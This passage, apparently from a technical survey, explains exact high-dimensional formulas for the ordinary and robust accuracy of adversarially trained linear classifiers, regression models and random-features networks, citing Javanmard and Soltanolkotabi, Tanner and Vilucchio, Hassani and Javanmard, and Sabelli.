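Bounds such as √d/ln d do not specify the constants. If N and d grow together at a fixed ratio, the errors of some adversarially trained models converge to values that can be calculated exactly. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, calculated these values for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The length of μ stays fixed as d grows, so the classes overlap much more than in Schmidt and colleagues' model, and even ordinary learning takes a number of examples proportional to d.

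1. The worst perturbation of any input lowers the score for its correct class by ε‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights for an l2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an l-infinity attack. Adversarial training therefore has no inner search to perform.
2. Ordinary accuracy is Φ(w·μ/|w|), where |w| is the Euclidean length, and robust accuracy is Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖)/|w|). Only three numbers about the d weights matter.
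3. As N and d grow, these three numbers settle at fixed values, whichever training examples happen to come up. The values solve an optimisation problem with a handful of variables.

The third step uses Gaussian comparison. The training problem contains N × d random numbers, one for each coordinate of each example. A theorem extending Gordon's inequality replaces them with two random vectors, one with N entries and one with d. For convex problems, the simpler version gives the same three numbers in the limit. The weights enter this version mainly through their lengths and their alignment with μ, so most of the d variables drop out.

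Physicists often use the replica method to derive the same kind of equations. They imagine several copies of the model trained on the same data and average over all possible datasets, which leaves a formula that depends only on how similar the copies are. They then extend this formula from whole numbers of copies to the limit of zero copies, which gives the behaviour of a single typical model. The last step is not rigorous, so mathematicians try to prove the equations by other methods.

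Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formulas predict an abrupt change in how adversarial training behaves. Suppose μ has length 1 and N = 2d. For l2 perturbations up to ε = 0.33, some flat boundary classifies every training example correctly under attack, and the predicted ordinary accuracy stays at 72% while robust accuracy falls from 72% to 60%. Ordinary accuracy stays constant because the attack reduces every example's distance to the boundary by the same ε, so the boundary with the widest gap does not move. Above 0.33, no flat boundary classifies all the attacked examples correctly, and ordinary accuracy starts to rise with ε. In their simulations with d = 400 and a μ of about this length, averages over 100 runs matched the predicted curves almost exactly at each ratio of N to d tested.

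The pattern is different for l-infinity perturbations, where adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy as long as the attacked examples are separable. Once they are not, it first raises ordinary accuracy and then lowers it. A bound with unknown constants could not show these reversals. For linear regression, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) reduces the problem to five variables and proves that, with unlimited data, adversarial training achieves the best possible trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy.

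### How small errors in the weights matter in high dimensions

An exact formula from Vilucchio and colleagues shows how closely a linear classifier must match the true one. They count only perturbations at right angles to the true weights, which cannot change the correct label. For Gaussian inputs of length about 1, the share of inputs on which such a perturbation of l2 size ε changes the model's answer is

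2Φ(ε√(d(1 − a²))) − 1,

where a is the cosine of the angle between the learnt and true weights. If a is 0.99, the two classifiers disagree on only 4.5% of ordinary inputs. Yet with ε = 0.05, label-preserving perturbations work on 30% of inputs at d = 3,072 and on 99% at d = 150,528. To keep that share constant as d grows, the angle has to shrink like 1/√d, and this takes more examples per coordinate.

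*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the coordinates into blocks that can differ in spread, in how much they reveal about the label and in how easily an attacker can change them. Eight equations determine the limiting errors, and simulations at d = 1,000 agree with these predictions. The proof uses approximate message passing, an algorithm whose progress in high dimensions can be described exactly by a few numbers.

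If all coordinates are of one kind, the effect of adversarial training shrinks in proportion to d/N, so it becomes negligible with plentiful data. With two or more kinds, the effect persists however large N/d becomes. Training with large enough perturbations along directions irrelevant to the label can then neutralise attacks in those directions without reducing accuracy. Defending directions informative about the label reduces vulnerability but increases ordinary errors. Tanner and colleagues found that spreading the protection evenly over all directions works well, because it mostly affects the fragile ones.

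### Beyond linear classifiers

These calculations depend on Gaussian inputs, a simple formula for the worst perturbation, and a convex training problem, in which gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution. They also tie the size of the perturbation to the length of μ, which stays fixed while the length of the inputs grows like √d. A deep network that learns its own features has no simple formula for the worst perturbation, and its training problem is not convex. Extensions therefore relax only some of these conditions.

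In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analysed adversarial training in the first of Bombari and colleagues' two models, a network with a random hidden layer in which training adjusts only the P output weights. They let N, d and P grow in proportion. They proved that replacing the hidden neurons' non-Gaussian outputs with Gaussian variables that have the same correlations leaves the limiting errors unchanged, so Gaussian comparison applies as before.

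The network predicts a number that is a linear function of the input plus noise. Without an attack, the error is lowest when P is as large as possible. Under attack, adding parameters beyond some point generally makes the adversarially trained model worse. When ε is 1 or more, an attack can shift the correct answer by as much as it typically varies, and the model does worse than one that always predicts zero, whatever the value of P. Simulations with d = 100 and N = 300 closely matched the theoretical curves. The harm from extra parameters is compatible with the law of robustness, because a smaller model can stay smooth by not fitting the noise. The result may not carry over to networks that train their first layer, because they can adapt their features to the task, unlike the random features used here.

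In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyses the whole course of training instead of only its end point. The model is still a single weighted sum of the inputs, and each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a fresh example, but the loss need not be convex. As d grows, the robust error follows a predictable curve that solves a system of differential equations, even at large learning rates. For least-squares regression, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training with a learning rate and a weight penalty that adapt during training. No constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, whereas a suitable constant rate does in ordinary least squares without noise.
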